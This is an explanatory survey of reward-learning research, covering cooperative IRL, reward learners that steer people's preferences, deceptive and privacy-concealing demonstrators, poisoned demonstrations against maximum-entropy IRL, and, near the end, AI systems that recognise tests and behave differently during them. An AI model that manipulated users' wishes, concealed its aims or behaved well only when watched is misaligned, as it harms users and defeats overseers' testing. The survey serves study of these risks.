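If the commuter knows that a navigation program is learning from her, she might one morning take a second road she likes almost as much as the river road, so that the program learns about both. The program can also influence her, because its questions and suggestions may change what she says she wants and eventually what she actually wants.

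### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises two objections to building a helpful robot with ordinary IRL. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts her reward will try to get coffee for itself, when it should be helping her get coffee. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that she makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches, which is a poor way to teach it. The robot would learn more if she showed it where the spare coffee is and it asked her what the buttons are for.

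Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a two-player game. At the start, a reward parameter θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the demonstrator sees its value. At each step both players observe the state and choose an action, and both receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the demonstrator's action and a_R the learner's. The learner has to work out θ from the demonstrator's actions. The rules don't require the demonstrator to teach or the learner to learn, but both can gain from it because they share the reward.

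Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent, and that the learner's best policy needs to depend only on the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the problem much easier than most games with hidden information, though it can still be very hard. The solution assumes that the players coordinate perfectly before the demonstrator sees θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy.

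Their smallest example shows why a demonstrator might act differently than she would alone. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the learner watches. The learner then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignored the learner, she would make two staples if θ was below 0.5 and two paperclips if it was above. A learner that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 more staples.

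Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Her reward from these | The learner makes | Reward from those | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the learner's. One of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Acting as a lone expert is therefore not always the best response to a learner that expects one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that they act as lone experts.

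### A detour that shows two good places

The main experiment applied the same idea to a robot on a grid. The demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of the available time. The learner then took over, starting from a random square, so it needed to know about more than the best place on the map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a map that has two areas of high reward. A demonstrator who is teaching visits both areas, whereas an expert acting alone goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the learner finds out little about the rest of the map.

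To choose a route τ, the teaching demonstrator maximises

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the route's feature totals and φ_θ is the average totals that the learner would expect from someone with her reward. The first term is the reward she collects on the way, and the second penalises a route that would give the learner the wrong impression.

Suppose area A is worth 1 per step and area B is worth 0.8, the demonstration lasts 10 steps, and η is 0.1. The learner expects someone with this reward to go sometimes to A and sometimes to B, spending an average of 6 steps in A and 4 in B.

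| Route | Steps in A | Steps in B | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Visit both, with 2 steps between them | 5 | 3 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

The detour reduces her own reward by 2.6 but scores better. If the learner later starts in B, with 10 steps left and A five steps away, staying there earns 8 and crossing to A earns 5. A learner that saw only the first route would probably cross.

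In the experiment, simulated demonstrators taught a maximum-entropy learner 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features. The learner did better with teaching demonstrations than with expert ones on all three measures: the reward it lost, the error in the reward it inferred, and the error in the behaviour predicted from that inferred reward. The F statistic, which compares the difference between the two kinds of demonstration with the random variation, was above 962 in every case (p < 0.0001). These results are very strong evidence of a difference but don't measure its size.

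Teaching worked best when the learner expected a moderately noisy demonstrator, because it could infer little from behaviour it assumed was random or perfect.

These simulated demonstrators knew exactly how the learner would interpret them. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) shows, for learners with preferences of their own, that a teacher who misjudges the learner can do harm even with perfect demonstrations. In a simplified version of the paper's example, stars give a reward of 1 per step and pluses 0.9, but the learner refuses to spend more than 10% of its time near the stars. An expert teacher stays at a star throughout. The learner matches the time she spends at each object as closely as it can, so it spends 10% of its time at the star and none at the plus, which she never visited, and gets an average reward of 0.1 per step. If the teacher knew about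 the refusal, she could stay at the plus, and the learner would get 0.9 per step.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

The learner can also be wrong about whether the demonstrator is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and must infer whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who is just walking (a literal demonstrator) takes the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it is forbidden. Someone who is teaching (a pedagogic demonstrator) always takes the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is.

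Suppose the robot thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls from 50% to 33%. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero. If she was actually being literal, a robot that assumed she was teaching is now certain that grass is not allowed, and it will be wrong a third of the time. If she was teaching and the robot assumed she was literal, it is left with more doubt than it needs.

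Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds for any game in which the two players share a payoff. A literal learner is one that assumes a literal demonstrator, and a pedagogic learner assumes a pedagogic one. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. pedagogic demonstrator, pedagogic learner;
2. pedagogic demonstrator, literal learner;
3. literal demonstrator, literal learner;
4. literal demonstrator, pedagogic learner.

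The proof has three steps. The pedagogic learner is the best response to a pedagogic demonstrator, so the first pair does at least as well as the second pair. The pedagogic demonstrator chooses her behaviour to help a literal learner, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal learner is the best response to a literal demonstrator, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

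Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal learner is more robust because, of the two mismatched pairs, the one with a literal learner ranks higher. But those pairs have different demonstrators, and a designer chooses only the learner. The ranking is consistent, for example, with payoffs of 100 for a pedagogic learner and 60 for a literal one when the person is teaching, and 45 and 50 when she is not. The literal learner would then lose 40 when the person is teaching, while the pedagogic learner would lose only 5 when she is not. The case for the literal learner therefore depends on how people behave.

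The test of this used an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each person steered through a grid of tiles in three colours to a goal worth 10 points, with each point worth two cents. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, people earned only their own points. In the teaching condition, they knew that another person would watch their route and then act in a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. People who were teaching visited more of the safe colours and often looped over safe tiles.

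The learner had to guess which of the eight rewards was the true one. As the theory predicts, a pedagogic learner watching people in the literal condition did significantly worse than a literal learner watching people who were teaching. More surprisingly, when people were teaching, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one, although the difference was not significant.

One reason is that people differ in how they teach. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of the people in the teaching condition better than the literal model, while the literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the other condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner was still more accurate in this simulation, so real people must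 have departed from the model in other ways too.

The pedagogic learner did no better when given a model that predicted people's routes much more accurately. Better prediction can even make inference worse, as a small example adapted from the paper's proof shows. Suppose three drivers prefer the river and six prefer the motorway. Of the three who prefer the river, two take the river road and one takes a back lane. Of the six who prefer the motorway, four take it and two take the lane. A model in which each group uses the lane a third of the time matches these choices exactly. A second model differs only in wrongly having the motorway group use the lane two-thirds of the time, and it gives the same choices a quarter of the probability that the first model does.

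A learner that considers both tastes equally likely has to guess the taste of each of the three drivers on the lane. Under the first model, the learner can't favour either taste. Under the second, the odds are two to one that a driver likes the motorway, and that guess is right for two of the three drivers. The second model's error happens to offset the learner's mistaken belief that the two tastes are equally common.

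### A learner that steers the answer

Cooperative IRL assumes that the demonstrator has a fixed reward and knows what it is. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a forum post, objects that people often don't know their own values and that a learner may be able to change them. Suppose the robot's first action, which can be manipulative (propaganda or drugs, for example), determines which of two rewards the person will pursue from then on. The robot can treat her later behaviour as evidence of a single, more complicated reward that she had all along. Formally, it has then only learned about her, even though its own action determined what she wants.

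A commenter on the post replies that the game may be too simple to represent manipulation, because both players see the whole state and the person's mind is not part of it. The commenter also doubts that this is a serious failing of cooperative IRL in particular, because any machine will have trouble working out what someone wants if she can't work it out herself.

A learner can steer someone without drugs, by changing how it asks a question. Suppose a navigation program asks a commuter whether she wants a quick trip or a scenic one, then scores itself on how well it provides what she asked for. Quick trips are easy to provide and score 10, while scenic ones score 1. If the program asks neutrally, she is equally likely to give either answer. If it first sends her a long message about traffic, she says "quick" 90% of the time, but the message annoys her, which takes 1 point off the score whichever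 trip she wants.

- The neutral question scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average.
- The leading question scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 8.1.

A program that maximises its expected score asks the leading question even if it has no aim of deceiving her, because her answer determines which score it can get.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse learners of this kind, which learn a reward and pursue it at the same time. They describe a learning process by P(R|h), the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The learner chooses the policy π that maximises

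Σ_h P(h|π) · Σ_R P(R|h) · R(h).

The learner's policy affects both how much reward it gets and which reward function it learns. Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process riggable if the expected reward function, Σ_h P(h|π) Σ_R P(R|h) R, depends on the policy. The navigation program's process is riggable because asking the neutral question leads on average to an equal mixture of the two rewards, while asking the leading question leads to a mixture of 90% and 10%.

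Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child choosing between banking, which brings a reward of 10, and medicine, which brings 1. The child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Even if the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, the child asks her and gets 9, because asking the father leads to only 1. Yet asking her is the worse choice both for a future banker and for a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its rewards.

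### Conditions that prevent steering, and their cost

A program can still exploit an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program then gets a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The program is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the program will swap the rewards.

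A stricter condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment that the learner can't change, and the learner's actions only help it find out those facts:

P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) · P(μ|h),

where μ ranges over the environments the learner might be in. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them just reveals what both think. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough, though the matching process may then use odd mixtures of rewards, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

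Defining the reward by a counterfactual can make any process uninfluenceable. A program whose task is to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If its task is instead to maximise the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched the program on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In the earlier example, the program would serve whichever wish the commuter would have expressed if asked the neutral question.

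Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The standard learner adopts the first answer it gets from either parent, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither. The counterfactual learner uses the answer the mother would give if asked, which is also the true reward in the experiment.

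| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
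| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the learner avoids asking because it correctly predicts that asking would commit it to medicine. In the second and third rows, a designer who looked only at the score this learner expects would think it was doing better than the counterfactual learner, when it was doing much worse.

The drawback is that people have to settle a great deal in advance, including the default behaviour behind the counterfactual and what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner can influence the people who modify it. Designers therefore have to choose between a process that the learner can't steer and one that they can easily correct. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise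 could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

### Whose preferences count when they change

The counterfactual works best if there is a fixed fact about what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, θ describes the person's current state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it just as they change the rest of the world. The same event can then be good when judged under one θ and bad under another.

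For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates each showing at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each one at 100, and he remains one as long as the showings continue. If he initially rates being left alone at zero, the totals over ten steps depend on whose ratings the system uses, those of the initial Bob or those of the conspiracy theorist.

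| Who judges each step | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

A system that uses the preferences a person had at the start follows preferences it has not yet influenced. This also lets people commit themselves in advance. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food, which wouldn't work if her later wishes always prevailed. But a system that serves only a person's first preferences will also resist changes they would welcome. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. A therapy chatbot might encourage the unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed when it first learned his preferences, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

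Scoring each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment respects the choices she is making now. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already do roughly this, because they count each click when it happens. But a system scored this way can sometimes earn more reward by changing the person. Over two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns as much total reward as not showing them, and over three steps it earns more. A system that planned only one step ahead would not try to change him, but Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

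Someone looking back has lived with the result, and we often trust a person who has recovered from an addiction over the person she was before. But successful influence also makes people approve of it afterwards. Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly, and she would then sincerely say that it had served her well.

A cautious system could influence people only when all their possible selves would approve. This rules out manipulating Bob and Alice, but it can also leave the system with no permitted actions. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

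The numbers alone don't determine whether the influence is acceptable. Suppose the system offers swimming lessons to a man who is afraid of water. He rates the first lesson at −100 and, once he can swim, each later one at 100. The table would be the same, but most people would approve of the influence. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, someone has to supply a judgement that the behaviour doesn't contain. The counterfactual rule also contains such a judgement, since it ignores every change of mind that the system causes, including the swimmer's. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

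### Choosing moves that reveal a reward

When the other player's reward is fixed, a learner can use its influence to infer that reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, October 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds. The learner is the leader, which knows its own reward and aims to infer the follower's to predict how the follower will respond to policies the leader hasn't tried.

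Suppose rangers patrol either the north or the south of a park, and a poacher, who knows how often they patrol each, chooses where to hunt. The rangers would like him to hunt in the south, where there are few animals. He may be an avoider, who prefers the area without rangers, or a tracker, who follows them because they lead him to animals. He gets a reward of 0.75 in the area he prefers and 0.25 in the other, and responds soft-optimally with β = 4.

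| Patrol | Avoider hunts in the south | Tracker hunts in the south |
|---|---|---|
| North and south equally often | 50% | 50% |
| Always north | 88% | 12% |
| Always south | 12% | 88% |

If the rangers divide their time equally, the two kinds of poacher behave identically. However much data the rangers collect, they can't tell which kind they face, so they can't know which fixed patrol would keep him in the south. A few days of patrolling only the north would probably reveal which kind he is. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, whichever single policy the leader observes from, two follower rewards can look the same and still call for opposite strategies.

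The rangers don't need the poacher's whole reward. If every trip were worth 10 more to him on days when they patrolled the north, his choice of hunting ground would stay the same, and so would their best patrol. Bergerault and colleagues therefore aim for what they call strategic identifiability. Let J(μ) be the leader's average reward when it commits to policy μ and the follower responds according to his true reward. The error in an inferred reward is

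max over μ of J(μ) − J(μ̂),

where μ̂ is the policy that would be best if the inferred reward were correct. An error about the follower that doesn't affect this difference costs the leader nothing, though it could matter to a leader with a different aim.

Their algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that tries a planned spread of policies. After that, it repeats three steps:

1. It fits the follower's reward to all the responses so far by maximum likelihood.
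2. It picks the policy whose response should be most informative about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain.
3. It plays that policy and records the response.

After K rounds of this, the leader's expected loss is roughly proportional to √(d/K), where d is the number of features in the follower's reward, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the loss. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on K by more than logarithmic factors in the hardest games. The warm-up required for the guarantee may be very long, because its length grows exponentially with β and the size of the follower's reward.

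They also tested the algorithm in a simulation of anti-poaching patrols where the poacher had up to 1,600 possible actions. It roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from examples of both sides playing an equilibrium. Real rangers would rarely have such examples.

The theory covers games with a single move by each side, repeated many times, and assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that the follower responds to each of the leader's policies without considering what the leader will learn from the response. That assumption would fail if a poacher realised that the rangers were experimenting and chose his hunting grounds to mislead them.

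## A demonstrator who conceals its aims

The poacher could mislead the rangers by hunting for a few days in the area he likes less, then going where they no longer expect him. He chooses his apparent mistakes for their effect on the rangers' beliefs, whereas a careless demonstrator's mistakes don't depend on who is watching. A learner that treats the poacher's apparent mistakes as noise will therefore draw the conclusion he wants.

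### A game between opponents

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a demonstrator who conceals its aims as a player in a zero-sum game. In their main example, the defender of a computer network doesn't know whether an attacker wants payment details or control of machinery. The attacker knows the reward parameter θ, while the defender knows only how likely each value is. At each step, both see the state s, then the attacker chooses action a and the defender simultaneously chooses action d. The attacker receives R(s,a,d,s′;θ) and the defender receives the negative of it. Both then see the actions and the new state s′, but neither sees the reward during the game. The attacker is worse off if the defender learns its aims, unlike the demonstrator in cooperative IRL, who benefits from being understood.

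If the defender knew the attacker's strategy π_A, it could update its belief b about θ by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = π_A(a|s,θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π_A(a|s,θ′) b(θ′).

An action that every kind of attacker takes equally often leaves the belief unchanged. The value of the game depends on this belief as well as on the state:

v(s,b) = max over π_A, min over π_D, of E[R + γv(s′,b′)].

An attacker therefore chooses an action both for its immediate reward and for its effect on what the defender believes. He may accept a smaller reward now so that the defender remains uncertain about his aims.

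Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thief who visits either a museum or a gallery on each of two nights, while a guard watches one of them. The museum is worth θ to the thief and the gallery 1 − θ, and he gets half the value if the guard is there. Old records show a thief with θ = 1/3, who preferred the gallery, but the present thief has θ = 2/3. A guard who relies on the records watches the gallery both nights, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum each time, or 4/3 in total.

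A guard who learns during the game tosses a coin on the first night. The thief goes to the museum and gets 1/2 on average. The guard concludes that the thief prefers the museum and watches it on the second night, so the thief gets 1/3 that night and 5/6 in total.

But a thief who expected this guard could do better by visiting the gallery first as a feint. He gets only 1/4 on average from that visit, but the guard then watches the gallery and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12.

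The full solution is simple if the thief's θ is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Let b be the guard's probability, after the first night, that the thief prefers the museum. The thief's expected gain on the second night is [1 + min(b, 1 − b)]/3, which is 1/2 if the guard thinks both preferences are equally likely and 1/3 if he is certain of the thief's preference. The table assumes that the guard knows how often each kind of thief visits the building it prefers on the first night, but not which kind he faces.

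| First-night visits to the preferred building | Gain, first night | Guard's certainty afterwards | Gain, second night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.500 | 100% | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| Three times in four | 0.438 | 75% | 0.417 | 0.854 |
| Half the time | 0.375 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.875 |

The thief does best by choosing at random on the first night, so that the guard learns nothing from his choice. He gives up 0.125 that night and gains 0.167 on the next. The guard can still limit him to 0.875 by going with probability 7/8, rather than always, to the building the thief visited on the first night. A feint is then no more profitable than an honest visit, so the guard can act well without finding out what the thief wants.

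Bayes' rule is of little practical use to the guard because he can't see the thief's strategy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a second, "dual" game, in which the thief chooses θ himself. Instead of a probability, the guard keeps a number for each possible θ and updates it from the actions and states he has seen. The strategy that solves the dual game is also the guard's best strategy in the original one.

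Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version of their method on simulated network attacks, with 20 random networks of each size and ten possible aims for the attacker. The attacker earned less against a defender who learned during the attack than against one who relied on an aim inferred from old attacks. Zhang and colleagues think this is because an attacker can deceive for only so long before having to pursue the real target. The comparison favours their method, though, because the aim inferred from old attacks was generally wrong, so the result is better evidence against relying on old records than of how well a defender can see through deception. The networks were also small, with at most 64 states.

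### Hiding a reward from an observer

The rangers may also have reason to hide their aims. If they patrol most often where the animals are, a poacher can use IRL on their patrols to find the animals. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) distinguishes two ways to prevent this. The rangers can hide the truth by behaving ambiguously, or show something false by behaving as if they cared about other places.

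In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied the first approach for a single journey. In their example, an escort driver in Paris is going to one of three destinations. An observer knows all three but not which one is real. The observer compares each step the driver takes with the best step towards each destination. The probability it assigns to a destination falls exponentially with the value the driver would have wasted if that destination were the real one.

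The study compared two kinds of deceptive driver with an honest one. The ambiguous driver keeps to routes that make sense for several destinations, and the irrational driver mixes honest steps with irrational ones. The observers were a simple inference program, which assumed the driver was honest, and 69 people, who knew that they might be deceived. The program and the people both identified the destination less reliably when the driver was deceptive. The irrational driver concealed more than the ambiguous one but earned less reward. The destination became clearer as the journey went on, as it did with the honest driver, because a driver who has to arrive somewhere eventually runs out of ambiguous steps.

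An observer who sees many journeys is harder to deceive. One older method of concealment chooses the most random policy whose average reward stays above a set minimum. Chirra and colleagues prove that this policy is soft-optimal for the true reward multiplied by some positive number. An observer who knows the policy and runs maximum-entropy IRL on it will therefore recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This holds however low the minimum is, unless the behaviour is completely random.

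Suppose, for example, that the commuter values the river road at 3, the motorway at 2 and the back lane at 0. With β = 1, she takes them on 71%, 26% and 4% of mornings, and her average reward is 2.64. If she hides her tastes by behaving as if β were 0.1, she takes them on 38%, 34% and 28% of mornings, and her average reward falls to 1.82. But an observer who assumes β = 1 still infers the correct ranking of the roads and, as with any wrong β, gets only the scale of the rewards wrong.

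Randomness delays the observer. An observer needs about 15 mornings in the first case and about 2,200 in the second to see, by a margin of two standard errors, that she prefers the river road to the motorway. In the simulations by Chirra and colleagues, the delay was short. After ten demonstrations, the best policy under the recovered reward earned almost as much as the best policy under the true one, even when the demonstrator had accepted a very low minimum.

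A demonstrator can hide its aims better, and give up less reward, by misleading the observer than by behaving more randomly. If the commuter takes the motorway on slightly more than half of mornings and the river road on the rest, an observer will conclude that she likes the motorway best. Her average reward is then just under 2.5, compared with 1.82 when she behaves more randomly.

Chirra and colleagues built a method called Max Misinformation on this idea. It rewards the agent for behaving differently from the best policy, provided its average true reward stays above a chosen minimum. They tested one version that measures the difference from whole runs and another that measures it from the states and actions visited. They compared both with an existing method that adds noise while the agent learns. The table shows the average correlation between the true reward and the one an observer recovered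 with perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour. A lower correlation means better concealment.

| Environment | Added noise | Misleading, by whole runs | Misleading, by visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The better version of Max Misinformation concealed the reward function only slightly more than added noise did, and the other version concealed it less than noise. The method's clearer advantage is that it keeps the agent's reward above a chosen minimum, whereas with added noise that reward varied widely between training runs. Raising the minimum made the recovered reward function more accurate, so an agent that has to perform better reveals more.

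This limit applies to any concealment of this kind. An observer who copies the agent's behaviour will also earn at least the minimum by the agent's own standards. He can therefore benefit from what the agent does here, even when concealment stops him from predicting what it would do elsewhere.

Chirra and colleagues also tested two observers designed to allow for deception. Each sorted the agent's behaviour into clusters and inferred a reward from only one, either the most visited cluster or one picked at random. Both did worse than ordinary IRL. This is only weak evidence that allowing for deception doesn't help, because neither observer modelled how the agent chooses its false targets. The earlier results on biased demonstrators suggest that a learner with a correct model of the deception might do much better.

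Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) studied the same trade-off for radars in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their radar adapts its signal to a moving target, and the target tries to infer from these signals what the radar is optimising. The radar chooses signals that are somewhat worse for its own purposes so that the target's estimate is poor.

### Demonstrations falsified on purpose

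Some demonstrators may want the learner to act badly. A company that collects driving records from the public, for instance, can't be sure that every contributor is honest. *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) examines how much harm a few false records can do to maximum-entropy IRL. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) gives a fuller account of the work.

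The harm is easy to calculate, because the method matches average feature totals. If a share δ of the demonstrations is malicious and the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the learned policy has the value

V_learned = (1 − δ)V_expert + δV_malicious.

Suppose an honest run earns an average true reward of 10 and a malicious run earns −40. If 10% of runs are malicious, the learned policy earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, half of what honest runs earn. The most damaging demonstrations are therefore the ones that earn the least true reward.

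A run that drives off a cliff would be easy to spot, so Alipanah requires the malicious runs' average feature totals to stay within a distance ε of the experts'. This also limits the learned policy's loss to at most δ·ε·‖w‖, where w is the vector of true reward weights. A learner with some trusted demonstrations could use them to enforce a small ε, though honest people with unusual habits might then fail the check too.

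The experiments used 1,000 demonstrations in each of two grid worlds. In CliffWorld, the agent has ten steps to reach a goal worth 10 without falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 10. Malicious runs making up 10% of the data did about as much damage as random runs making up 50%, under the same limit on ε. If the formula holds, each malicious run was about five times as harmful as a random one.

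Alipanah and Pant report a smaller ratio in the abstract of the conference paper, saying that altering 10% of the demonstrations did up to three times as much damage as adding 10% random ones. A poster on the work, *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (2025), reports that 10% malicious demonstrations lowered average return by about 10 points. It also reports a much milder loss when the malicious runs stayed close to the experts' feature totals, even if there were many of them, which is what the cap on damage predicts.

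In the other grid world, Four Rooms, malicious runs were still worse than random ones, but the difference was smaller and performance fell more gradually. Alipanah attributes this to the larger grid, the longer runs of 50 steps and the milder penalties.

Alipanah also tried to detect the malicious runs without labels. A neural network compressed each run into a short list of numbers, and she plotted the results to see whether the two kinds of run separated. In Four Rooms the two kinds were clearly separate, and runs with a larger ε lay further from the expert runs. In CliffWorld, where a small share of bad data did the most harm, the groups overlapped. These tests were preliminary, and she didn't measure how well the learner performs without the suspicious runs.

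She suggests more robust methods for future work, including giving outlying runs less weight, planning for the worst plausible set of demonstrations, and inferring several rewards from different parts of the data. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which gives erratic demonstrators less influence, may not help, because a malicious demonstrator can be consistent.

The attacker in these experiments knew the environment and all the honest demonstrations, so the results are close to a worst case. The experiments also tested only maximum-entropy IRL in small grids. But the formula depends only on feature matching, so we should expect similar harm from other methods that match average features and treat all demonstrations as equally trustworthy.

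### A demonstrator that can recognise a test

Developers test an AI system before release and infer from its behaviour how it will act afterwards. A system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* what a test can establish in that case.

His theorem has three assumptions:

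- the test covers a finite set of situations;
- the system's policy may depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested;
- at least two of the possible policies behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, the two policies produce test results with the same probabilities, so no way of scoring the results can tell them apart, even if the test is repeated. Passing shows only that a system has one of the policies that can pass, and some of those may behave badly elsewhere.

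Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. After release, the guardrails are there only half the time, though the lava is just as dangerous.

| | Guardrails present | Guardrails absent |
|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | Takes the safe path | Takes the safe path |
| Conditional policy | Takes the safe path | Takes a risky shortcut |

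If an observer gives the two policies equal probability before the test, they are still equally probable after 1,000 safe crossings. The conditional policy belongs to an agent that also wants to save steps and treats the guardrails as a sign of a test. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that has no such aim but has learned to navigate by the guardrails and fails without them. It would pass the test too. An accident after release would rule out the robust policy but wouldn't by itself show whether the agent was strategic or fragile.

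The theorem is easy to prove, because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and doesn't claim that tests are useless. It is useful because it shows what a tester has to rule out before treating good behaviour as evidence of good aims.

If the test situations are a random sample of real use and the system can't recognise them as tests, the results support a statistical guarantee, even though any finite test leaves some situations out. A system that misbehaves in 1% of situations would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once in 300 such tests. Evaluation awareness removes this guarantee, because the system may behave well in exactly the situations that the testers sample.

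How far behaviour can differ depends on how much the signal reveals. Let Z be everything the system can observe, R whether it is in a test or in real use (each equally likely), and I(Z;R) the mutual information between them, which is zero if Z gives no clue. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two settings by at most

√(2·I(Z;R)).

Suppose a system can tell tests from real use only by a cue that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real uses. The mutual information is about 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, so the bound is about 0.20. A system that misbehaved whenever the cue was absent would do so in 40% of tests and 60% of real uses, a difference of 0.20, which is about as large as the bound allows. Making tests harder to recognise therefore limits how misleading they can be, although testers may not know every cue that a system can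 use.

Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to produce a small language model that complies when signs of a test are explicit but does not reliably comply when they are only implied. This shows that such a model is possible, but not that models become like this unintentionally.

AI models do sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Awareness was judged by whether the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Such a figure is hard to convert into a bound on behaviour, because a model may mention the test and act as it would have anyway, or recognise the test without writing this down.

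### Evidence from inside the model

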